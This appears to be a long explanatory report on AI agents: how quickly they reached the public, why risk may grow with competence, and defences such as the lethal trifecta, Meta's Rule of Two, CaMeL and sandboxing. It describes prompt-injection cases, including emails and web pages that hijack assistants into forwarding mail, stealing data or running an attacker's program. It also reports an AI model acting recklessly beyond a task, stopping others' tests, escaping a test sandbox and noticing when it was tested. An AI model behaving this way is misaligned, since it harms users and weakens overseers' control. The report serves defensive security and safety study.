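| Connect the calendar and email | Write code for each service | Describe each service as a tool, or add a ready-made connector |
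| Add a new request, such as "find Omar's email first" | Collect more data and retrain | Edit the prompt |
| Test | Check the paths the programmer wrote | Try sample requests; there are too many possible paths to check them all |

Foundation models shortened every step to deployment except the last one, testing. The 2019 assistant could do only what somebody had planned, so a tester could work through the plan, but the 2024 assistant may respond to an unusual email in a way that nobody expected.

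An agent that is quick to build isn't necessarily useful. At their workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a specific book at one of Washington's public libraries, and it chose the wrong title and the wrong branch. In earlier attempts, it had once got only the title right and once got both right.

### Where the savings came from

Developers saved the most work by replacing a dataset and a training run with a prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built an assistant that could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes by describing these tools in the prompt and telling the model to check whether a request needed one. With an older OpenAI model, they also had to prompt the model to alternate between reasoning and acting, as in ReAct. GPT-4, a better model, left them less to do because it needed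 only the tool descriptions and direct instructions.

Developers also no longer needed a model of their own. Since 2020, OpenAI has sold access to its models through an API, a connection that lets one program use another over the internet. Customers of any size can start using a new model on the same day, without buying the computers that run it. Greshake's group could change the model in their assistant by changing the API call. Because the provider controls the model centrally, it can also withdraw a feature from everyone at once. In July 2023, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing for almost three months because the feature sometimes displayed paywalled articles.

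Standard interfaces then reduced the work of connecting tools. Before June 2023, a developer had to prompt the model to write its requests in a fixed format and then write code to interpret them. That month OpenAI introduced function calling, using models trained to return a tool's name and inputs in a structured form. Each service still needed its own connection to each agent product. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, gave both sides a common format. Connecting five agent products to twenty services takes a hundred separate integrations without a standard, but only twenty-five if each product and service supports a common format once. But a connector's description also goes into the prompt, which gives a dishonest supplier another place to plant instructions.

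The last saving comes after launch, because a provider can upgrade the model behind an agent already in use. In June 2023 OpenAI pointed the name "gpt-4" at a new version two weeks after announcing it. Developers who wanted the old version had to request it by its dated name. Dana, who only sees the assistant, would have had no notice. She would usually benefit, since Toner and colleagues attribute most of the recent gains in agents' performance to better underlying models.

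An upgrade can also break a working product. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the new version put formatting marks around the code. A person would ignore the marks, but software that ran the model's output directly would fail. A developer would soon notice that failure, but could miss a change in how readily the model obeys instructions in a stranger's email until someone sent such an email.

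### From research to product to attack

The dates for three abilities give a rough test of whether all this brought agents to the public sooner. The research column lists early systems built on pretrained models, and the product column lists the first systems that a large company offered to the public.

| Ability | Research result | Public product | Published attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | December 2021: WebGPT | February 2023: Bing Chat | February 2023, on a replica; by May 2023, on Bing Chat itself |
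| Tool use | May 2022: models from AI21 Labs and Google that could call outside programs | March 2023: ChatGPT plugins, for a small group at first | February 2023, on a replica; May 2023, on plugins |
| Computer use | May 2023: Google's Pix2Act, which worked from screenshots | October 2024: Anthropic's computer use beta | October 2024, two days after the release |

"First" is debatable in several of these cells. For example, Perplexity, then a small start-up, offered a search chatbot two months before Microsoft launched Bing Chat. Still, the gaps between research and product were about 14, 10 and 17 months, so they did not steadily shrink. The gap was longer for the older approach. *World of Bits* trained agents to use a mouse and keyboard in 2017, seven years before a major developer sold that ability for general use. Foundation models clearly made it faster to build an application, but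 the dates are weaker evidence that the models shortened the time from a laboratory result to a product. The comparison also covers only three successful cases and leaves out research that never became a product.

Once one company had released a product, competitors could follow quickly. Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator three months later, on 23 January 2025, according to press reports cited in *The Rise of AI Agents* (Wong and Saade, 2025).

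The attacks took much less time to develop than the products had. In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT fetch a user's private email through a plugin. He also published the computer use attack, in which a web page got Claude to download and run a program that gave him control of the machine. Prompt injections are written in ordinary language, so an outsider can start trying them as soon as a product is available.

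### An attack described as the products appeared

Greshake and colleagues published the first version of their paper in February 2023, about two weeks after Microsoft opened Bing Chat to its first users. They had built their replica assistants before the launch, guessing what future products would look like. Until then, most work on prompt injection had assumed the attacker was the person typing. Greshake's group introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through retrieved web pages or email, and compared processing such text to running a stranger's code.

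They tried the idea on their replicas, on Bing Chat and on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. In one test on a replica, a malicious email caused the assistant to forward the same email to the user's contacts, and other assistants might then read it and do the same. In another, the assistant saved part of an attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read the notes and was hijacked again.

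Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and the researchers placed hidden instructions in pages on their own machine. One instruction told it to find out the user's name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat began with small talk about the user's plans and job, then used what it learned to persuade the user to follow a link. The researchers had not scripted the conversation. Bing Chat also obeyed some web page instructions that its filters would have blocked if the user had typed them. Microsoft had apparently built the filters to guard against users, but the new feature also brought in text written by other people.

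The paper showed that these attacks were possible, and the researchers reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, but it gives no attack success rates. The replicas used prepared emails and web pages, and the researchers could not test ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft's office assistant because they had no access to them. Attacks on Copilot became much less effective inside larger programs. The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI and Microsoft and argued that companies were adding models to products without adequate safety evaluations.

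### Months of testing and years of adoption

GPT-4 is the best example of a developer delaying a model's release. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, spent more than six months on safety work with help from over fifty outside experts, and released it on 14 March 2023. (Developers have since written rules that can delay a release further.) But Microsoft disclosed on the day of the release that Bing Chat had been running on GPT-4, so part of the public had already been using the model for five weeks. OpenAI's testers also couldn't examine every product that other companies would build on GPT-4, or know which inboxes and accounts those products would have access to.

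Organisations have been much slower to adopt AI than developers have been to release it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, the figure was about 10%. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions" instead, and measured use jumped to about 18% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Growth since that change is easier to interpret. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 17% to 20% between December and early May, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure as 25.0%. Another 28.2% of establishments expect to use AI within six months.

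Other surveys give higher figures because they ask different people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms were using AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Firm size probably explains some of the difference, since most US businesses are very small. In Census data charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

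The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. In 2023, 21% used AI at work at least occasionally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. About half said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. Some employees may therefore be choosing how to use AI before their employer has set any rules.

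These figures don't measure the use of agents. Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises* that in 2025 most employees who used AI at work used chatbots, and only 14% used coding assistants. Agent use has grown faster in programming. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study.

### Permission in one click

Once people start using an agent, they can give it more access in seconds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session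 with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more requests.

People were more critical of plans the agent asked them to approve, and rejected 39% of them. Experience also seems to change how people supervise an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They paid less attention to individual steps and more to the work as a whole. This may be sensible when mistakes can be reversed, but interrupting an agent after it has leaked a password is too late to prevent the leak.

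Providers can also change permissions for many users at once. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, instead of human approval, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The company cited its figures on human approval as part of the case for the change. Whether or not the new check is safer, the decision didn't follow automatically from having a stronger model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

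Release, adoption and the granting of permissions can therefore happen at very different speeds. Dana's firm might wait two years before trying an assistant, then connect it to the company accounts on the first afternoon. A survey would count the firm as a slow adopter, even though the connection that put its money at risk took only minutes to set up.

### What security reviewers have to do differently

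A security review before launch covers one combination of model, harness and permissions. If the provider replaces the model a month later, the results may no longer hold, even though the developer hasn't changed any code. Developers can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version of the model and running a fixed set of tests, including emails with planted instructions, before each upgrade. Delaying an upgrade also has drawbacks, because providers eventually retire old versions and a new one may be harder to hijack.

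An assistant needs another security review when it is connected to a new tool. Even if it has safely managed a calendar for a year, it poses different security risks once Dana gives it access to a payment service. A standard connector lets Dana do this without a programmer, who might have asked whether a review was needed. Reviewers can check some things before they know which model the assistant will use, such as whether it can send money and who must approve a transfer.

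Building faster also helps testers. Greshake's group had a working replica of a product category before the main products existed, so a company could have run similar attacks before launch. Outside researchers still need access to the finished product, because a replica may lack the product's filters or have weaknesses of its own.

The short gaps between release and attack don't measure how much harm followed. Rehberger and Greshake's group were demonstrating weaknesses, and a quick public demonstration can lead to a fix before criminals use the same method. A short gap also doesn't prove that the developer skipped testing, since a company may know about a weakness and release the product with a warning, as Anthropic did with computer use.

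Fast deployment isn't evidence of competence. Auto-GPT appeared about two weeks after GPT-4, and users could give it free access to their computers before anyone had shown that it could do the tasks they gave it.

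## The view that risk grows with competence

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but decided not to release it to the general public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. According to the model's safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview was the company's best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure it had, meaning its behaviour came closest to what the developer intended. Yet Anthropic also thought the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

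### The mountain guide

Anthropic explains how risk can grow with competence by comparing a careless novice mountain guide with a careful, experienced one. The experienced guide's clients may be in more danger despite the guide's care, because people hire better guides for harder climbs, and better guides can take them to the most remote parts of those climbs.

On an easy path, everyone is safer with the experienced guide, just as Dana is safer with a more competent assistant as long as it only books her meetings. The comparison doesn't imply that skill makes any particular climb more dangerous.

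Anthropic describes three mechanisms by which risk grows with competence. The first is that a more capable model does more harm when it fails. If it misunderstands a request or pursues an unwanted aim, it uses all its skill in doing so, and Mythos Preview was exceptionally skilled at breaking into computer systems. A strong agent may get into a locked folder where a weak one would probably give up.

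Competent models also tend to use methods that ordinary users find harder to follow. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to tidy her customer list, and it writes a program that merges records from three different systems. She can see that the list is shorter, but she can't easily tell whether the program has combined two customers who share a name.

Finally, a model that usually succeeds is most useful when it can work for hours with wide access, so its users have a reason to allow both and to check on it less often. At Anthropic, staff often gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and interacted with it less frequently because it seemed so reliable. They then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, in which the model typically took reckless measures to finish a task.

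Anthropic attributes the added risk to the model's capabilities and the new uses they allow, not to any decline in alignment. Anthropic's companion document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating concentrates on misaligned actions inside a powerful organisation, such as tampering with safety research, that could make a later catastrophe more likely. It leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, such as Dana's assistant inviting the wrong Omar.

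The Anthropic update separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. A model can therefore make fewer attempts than its predecessor and still be riskier. The company expects a much more capable model with the same tendencies to get a higher rating, and concludes that work on safeguards has to speed up just to keep risk low. It sees no fundamental barrier to this in the near future. In its view, then, risk grows with competence unless safeguards improve quickly enough.

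### Three earlier arguments

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic: reaching a goal without being told how, affecting the world without a person in between, behaving as if pursuing a measurable objective, and making decisions that depend on one another over a long period. For a literature review, a search engine leaves the user to choose and read the papers, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic.

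Many of the harms that concerned Chan and colleagues are slow and spread across society. One of their examples is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped raise housing costs across the United States. They also feared that people would hand over so many decisions to software that they could no longer govern themselves collectively, or that a small group of developers would gain most of the power.

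On this view, greater capability increases risk partly because people give better systems more work. It also makes reward hacking easier. A system hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In a boat-racing video game, for example, one program collected more points by circling forever than by finishing the course. Chan's group cites research in which larger models or longer training abruptly increased reward hacking, because more capable models are better at finding such loopholes.

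In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) focus on autonomy rather than competence. They argue that the more control a user gives up, the greater the risk to people. Their scale of autonomy has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

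The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, collected descriptions of agents from products, surveys and news reports, and considered how each level of autonomy affects fourteen values. They concluded that privacy, safety and security suffer as autonomy increases, while efficiency and helpfulness may improve. They based these conclusions on reasoning and did not count failures at each level. As a historical example, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

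An agent can rank as highly autonomous on this scale without being competent. Auto-GPT could hardly finish a task, but it belongs at the top level because it could write and run code. The top level is also ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues' table includes any agent that creates and executes code, which would cover ordinary programming agents. Elsewhere they specify code "beyond predefined constraints", which could exclude an agent confined to a sandbox. Their clearest link between risk and competence is trust, since people are more likely to believe a system's errors if it is usually right.

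In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim, though they write mainly about future systems that surpass people. They argue that more capable agents are more likely to escape human control, because an agent must be good enough at skills such as hacking and deception to do so. They also argue that a more capable agent can do more damage once it has escaped, for example by designing a biological weapon or controlling robots.

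Bengio and colleagues also argue that capable agents will be more likely to pursue the wrong thing. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they train a model on an approximation. Under Goodhart's law, that approximation stops being useful once somebody optimises for it hard enough. The paper illustrates this with an apocryphal story about a nail factory. When managers set a quota for the number of nails, the factory made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and when they set a quota by weight, it made a few enormous ones. Optimising for the measure also advances the real goal at first, but a strong optimiser reaches the point where it no longer does.

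| | What increases the risk | What happens to the rate of failure | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Greater agency, and institutions' reliance on it | Reward hacking can increase abruptly | Study harms before deployment; perhaps bar highly agentic systems from some sectors |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Control that users give up | Errors can build up over many steps | Keep agents partly under human control |
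| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence combined with goals and the freedom to act | It rises with capability | Develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and use it to check agents |
| Anthropic | Capability and the new uses it allows | It fell with Mythos Preview, but failures could do more harm | Improve safeguards faster |

The biggest disagreement is in the third column. Bengio's group expect more capable agents to misbehave more often, while Anthropic reports one that misbehaves less often but is still more dangerous. Anthropic's view is harder to refute with a good safety score, because Anthropic already assumes the agent has one. Bengio's group expect Scientist AI, their proposed alternative, to become safer as developers give it more computing power, so they don't object to competence as such.

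### The argument as premises

Combining these sources gives an argument with four premises:

1. A failure by a more competent agent can do more harm.
2. People give a more competent agent more permissions and supervise it less.
3. A more competent agent is worth more to a criminal who misuses or hijacks it.
4. Failures do not become rare fast enough to offset the other changes.

If all four are true, total risk grows with competence unless somebody strengthens the safeguards.

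It is partly true by definition that a more competent agent's failures can do more harm, since some of the extra tasks it can complete are harmful. How much more harm competent agents do is an empirical question, and so are the premises about permissions and criminals, because they concern how people behave. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the danger of misuse, but this precaution isn't evidence of how much criminals would have gained, and the same skills help defenders.

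The premise about the failure rate is also empirical, and the conclusion depends on it most. If failures became ten times as harmful but a hundred times as rare, total harm would fall. None of the four sources measures both the harm per failure and the failure rate across a series of models. Mitchell's group give reasons to expect the rate to stay high when an agent takes many steps, and Bengio's group offer a theory of why it might rise, but neither shows how fast it changes in practice.

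### Can limits, checks and caution break the link?

An agent needs access as well as skill to do damage. An assistant that can only read a user's calendar can't empty her bank account, however good the model is at hacking. People who think risk grows with competence reply that competence includes the ability to get past such limits. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview better than earlier models at working around restrictions, and did not rely on limited access alone to rule out any of the dangers it studied. An early version of the model, told to try to escape from a restricted computer, reached the open internet.

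However, the Anthropic system card also supports the objection. Outside testers put an early version of the model in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, and it found no new way out. The reply is therefore strong when limits are badly maintained, but it relies on a prediction that later models will get past well-maintained ones.

When an agent's methods are hard to follow, users may still be able to check its result, but a correct result can hide harm done elsewhere. An early version of Mythos Preview stopped a researcher's test as requested, but also stopped similar tests belonging to everyone else. Checking the result might be enough for some tasks. For example, a person can see that a list is in order without understanding how a program sorted it. A second model can also monitor steps that a person would miss.

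Automated checks have gaps as well. Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, but did not recognise how much risk the early versions posed. Its automated tests could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the problems arose. Monitoring of real use did reveal such cases, but only after the model had acted. Chan and colleagues add that inspecting one decision may not reveal the plan it belongs to. To explain why companies want systems that find their own solutions, they cite a confusing move that the Go program AlphaGo made in its winning match against the champion Lee Sedol. The example also shows why such systems are hard to supervise, because a move that looks strange may be a mistake or an excellent idea.

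People decide how much autonomy to give a system, and Chan's group acknowledge that handing over decisions is "not inevitable", but they argue that the incentives to do so are strong. A system that needs less supervision is cheaper to run, so a cautious company may lose business to a less cautious one, and each company may think its own contribution to the danger is too small to matter. Anthropic's experience supports this argument, since its staff relaxed their supervision even though the company was looking for this kind of risk.

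But access can also grow without competence, as it did with Auto-GPT. Chan and colleagues thought frequent failures would discourage companies from deploying agents less than hype and heavy investment would encourage them. If they are right, some of the growth in permissions would have happened even without better models.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, criticize the guide comparison for treating risk as something a client accepts voluntarily from a trusted expert. They think AI is more like an airliner's engine and the public like its passengers, who can't avoid the risk as easily as a climber who can choose a different mountain. They don't dispute the comparison's conclusion. If anything, their objection makes it more worrying, because Dana's customers may suffer from her assistant's mistakes without having agreed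 to its use.

### Findings that should change a holder's mind

The strongest evidence against the view that risk grows with competence would be that failures become rarer faster than they become more harmful. Showing this would take records of real use over several generations of models that measure both the number of incidents and the damage they caused. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic changed its training after the early incidents, and the final version of Mythos Preview showed none of the same severe misbehaviour, so a developer can lower the rate of such failures in a highly capable model. But in June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in alignment tests and still sometimes acted recklessly.

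Anthropic's own risk ratings have risen since 2025, but this is only weak evidence for the view. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating, then rated Mythos Preview higher. In August 2026 it raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributed the August change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a measured rise in capability. The ratings are also judgements by people who already accept that risk grows with competence.

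A different kind of study could test the claim about permissions by comparing changes in what firms let their agents do after a model upgrade with changes over the same period at firms that kept the old model. If both groups widened access equally, competence would not be the cause. People who believe that risk grows with competence would also have reason to reconsider if well-maintained sandboxes continued to contain models much better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

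Bengio's group would have reason to change their minds if agents became steadily less deceptive and less prone to reward hacking as the computing power used to train them grew. This would have to be shown in tests that a model couldn't tell from real use, because a capable model might behave well only when it detects a test. Such tests are hard to design. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point to Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

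## The view that risk depends mainly on what an agent is allowed to do

Many security engineers prefer not to rely on a model behaving well, even if it does well in tests. They assume somebody will eventually fool it, so they try to limit the damage. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to one user of a computer. An operating system should stay secure even if that user falls for a scam, and they want the software around a model to give the same protection when somebody tricks the model.

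On this view, a trick that does little harm when an AI assistant can only read a user's calendar can be disastrous when the assistant can also open files and send mail. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the potential damage from a failure "scales directly with the level of trust and permissions a user has granted". The Forum offers this as a principle and gives no measurements.

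Better models have not yet solved prompt injection. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, says models have improved at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", writes that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends fifty differently worded emails through a filter that catches 95% of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it.

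### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A data thief needs private data to steal, untrusted content in which to place instructions for the agent, and an outside connection through which to send the data out. Dana's assistant has all three because it reads her inbox, strangers can write to that inbox, and the assistant can send email.

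Taking away any one of the three stops the theft but makes the assistant less useful. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works through the options for a similar email assistant.

| Ability removed | How the assistant changes | What Dana loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads mail only from senders she trusts | Help with enquiries from new customers |
| Private data | It works without her inbox, files or accounts | Most of its value, since it can't find Omar's email or see when she is free |
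| Outside communication | It writes only to recipients she trusts, or waits for her approval | Speed, and the freedom to leave it working alone |

Willison usually recommends restricting outside communication because that reduces an agent's usefulness least. This is difficult because an agent can leak data without sending a message. When it opens a web address or loads a picture, the request itself can carry information to whoever runs the site. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an example. Anthropic had limited the addresses that Claude could open, but in July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a malicious site could still obtain a user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links Claude followed. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

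OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, also restricts outgoing requests. Planted instructions can still reach the model and may make its answers wrong. Willison approves of the design because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings can't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

### Meta's Rule of Two and least privilege

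The trifecta describes theft, but a hijacked agent can do harm without sending anything out. It might delete Dana's order book, for example. Meta's Rule of Two covers this case as well. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
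- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's travel assistant, which reads the open web and knows the customer's details, has to ask before it books or pays. Its research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely, but only in a browser that isn't logged in to anything. A programming agent with access to the company's internal systems may read only material from authors the company trusts. An agent can also change configuration during a job. For instance, it can browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

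Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. It also expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve anything.

The rule supplements an older principle, least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions its current task needs. Official security standards also include this principle. To book a meeting with Omar, Dana's assistant needs to search for his emails and create one calendar entry, but her password would let it do far more. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions when a task requires them and revoking them immediately afterwards.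 This would be inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

### Software limits and model judgement

The Forum distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. Ordinary software enforces deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and limits on network access. Probabilistic controls rely on a model's judgement, and include training a model to distrust outside text and using a second model to look for attacks.

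If Dana tells her assistant to write only to people in her address book, she is using a probabilistic control, whereas a harness that checks every recipient against the address book is a deterministic one.

However, software enforces a badly drawn rule as strictly as a good one. Willison describes a November 2025 attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools refused to open a protected file, so the agent read it through the command line, which the restriction didn't cover. The browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included one where anybody could collect data.

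Probabilistic controls can also outperform people. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers refused 13.6% of them overall, while the company's automated check would have blocked 89%. Anthropic also commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with the check switched on. Willison accepts that the check is safer than asking people to approve every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation and notes that it would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The Forum recommends combining probabilistic controls with strict software limits, since the limits alone may leave an agent too restricted to be useful.

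### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL is meant to let an agent keep all three of the trifecta's abilities and still be secure. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They built on Willison's 2023 proposal, in which one model plans the work without ever seeing outside text, while another reads that text but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with an example much like this one: Dana asks her assistant to find Omar's address in her last email and send him a reminder about Tuesday's meeting.

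| Step | What happens | What a planted instruction could do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planning model sees only Dana's request and writes a short program: get the email, extract the address, send the reminder | Nothing, because this model never reads the email |
| Fetch | An interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan line by line, gets the email and labels it as untrusted | Nothing yet |
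| Extract | The reading model, which has no tools, returns an email address | Make it return the attacker's address |
| Label | The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email | Nothing |
| Check | Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy: send if the recipient is trusted, otherwise ask Dana | Succeed only if the policy or Dana approves the address |

Fixing the plan in advance stops a stranger's email from adding a step, such as forwarding Dana's mail. The email can still corrupt the data that the plan uses, and Debenedetti's group pointed out that Willison's original design had no defence against this. They added the labels, which record where each piece of data came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

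CaMeL gives much less protection against the other two dangers. Tallam and Miller (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025) note that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it wouldn't stop Dana if she were the fraudster. It could also write to the wrong Omar if both Omars were trusted contacts.

### What the protection costs

Very few attacks have got past CaMeL in tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. *CapLite* (2026) recorded 20 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts. CaMeL's developers had found it more secure than several simpler defences, including AgentDojo's method of restricting the agent's tools.

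The loss in completed tasks is much larger. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% from the original evaluation. In *SecureClaw*'s test, only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks were completed, but the test used an adapted version of the software and the paper promotes a rival defence. CaMeL also needs more computation. *CapLite*, which presents another rival, measured 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for an agent with no defence.

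*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) helps to show how much CaMeL's policy checks reduce the work it completes. It reports tests on 16 banking tasks with two models, with and without the checks. Without them, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other, and 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, but completion fell to 37.5% for both models, a loss of nearly half the useful work on this small set of tasks.

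Many of the lost tasks were legitimate but resembled an attack. If Dana asks the assistant to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, untrusted data has to determine where the money goes. If she asks it to read a file and pay whatever the file requests, an attacker who alters the file can redirect the payment without changing the plan. CaMeL can reliably prevent that only by refusing the whole task.

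A defence that relies on a model's judgement may sometimes be the better choice. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly written attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove planted instructions, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. A hospital might choose CaMeL for its patient records, while Dana might prefer PromptArmor for booking meetings.

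More competent models seem to cope better with CaMeL's restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policy checks on five models. The share of industrial tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate security test, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL gave it no measurable benefit there, although Peters-Gill's group warn that attackers who adapt their methods might have done better.

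The same researchers found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. In one demonstration, an agent summarised a database that contained a planted instruction, and the summary became part of a second agent's instructions. The second agent then sent job applicants' details to an outside address, even though CaMeL protected each agent separately. The researchers stopped all the attacks in their test by keeping instructions and data apart whenever one agent called another.

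CaMeL is also a poor fit for agents that control a screen, because the planning model can't look at the screen before deciding what to do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation it might meet. Their agent kept at most 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, the desktop test. An attacker still couldn't add actions to the plan, but could use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into an action the plan already contained. *INFUSE* (2026) found that a control using CaMeL's main principle, but not the whole system, made almost no difference to the success of attacks on command-line agents.

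### Borrowing from operating systems

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an agent from scratch. Pirch and colleagues studied how much developers could gain from methods that operating systems have used for decades. They tested OpenClaw and three similar agents. OpenClaw is a free assistant that runs on the user's computer and connects to email, files and messaging. People extend these agents with "skills", add-ons that often come from strangers.

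The researchers tried 16 attacks, each delivered through a malicious skill or through messages from someone the agent would talk to. OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, failed against all 16. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, failed against 11. Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, failed against 7 of the 15 that applied to it, and IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, failed against 7 of 12.

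Sandboxing made a clear difference. Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as stored passwords and the agent's own program files. Nanobot blocked all five, and IronClaw and NemoClaw blocked four each. The two exceptions came from small mistakes in how the developers had implemented their protections. Pirch's group think many of the remaining attacks would fail against other established methods, including separate permissions for each skill, filters on outgoing messages and logs that an agent can't rewrite. All four agents let one user extract another's data and messaged people they shouldn't have contacted, because none had protection against either.

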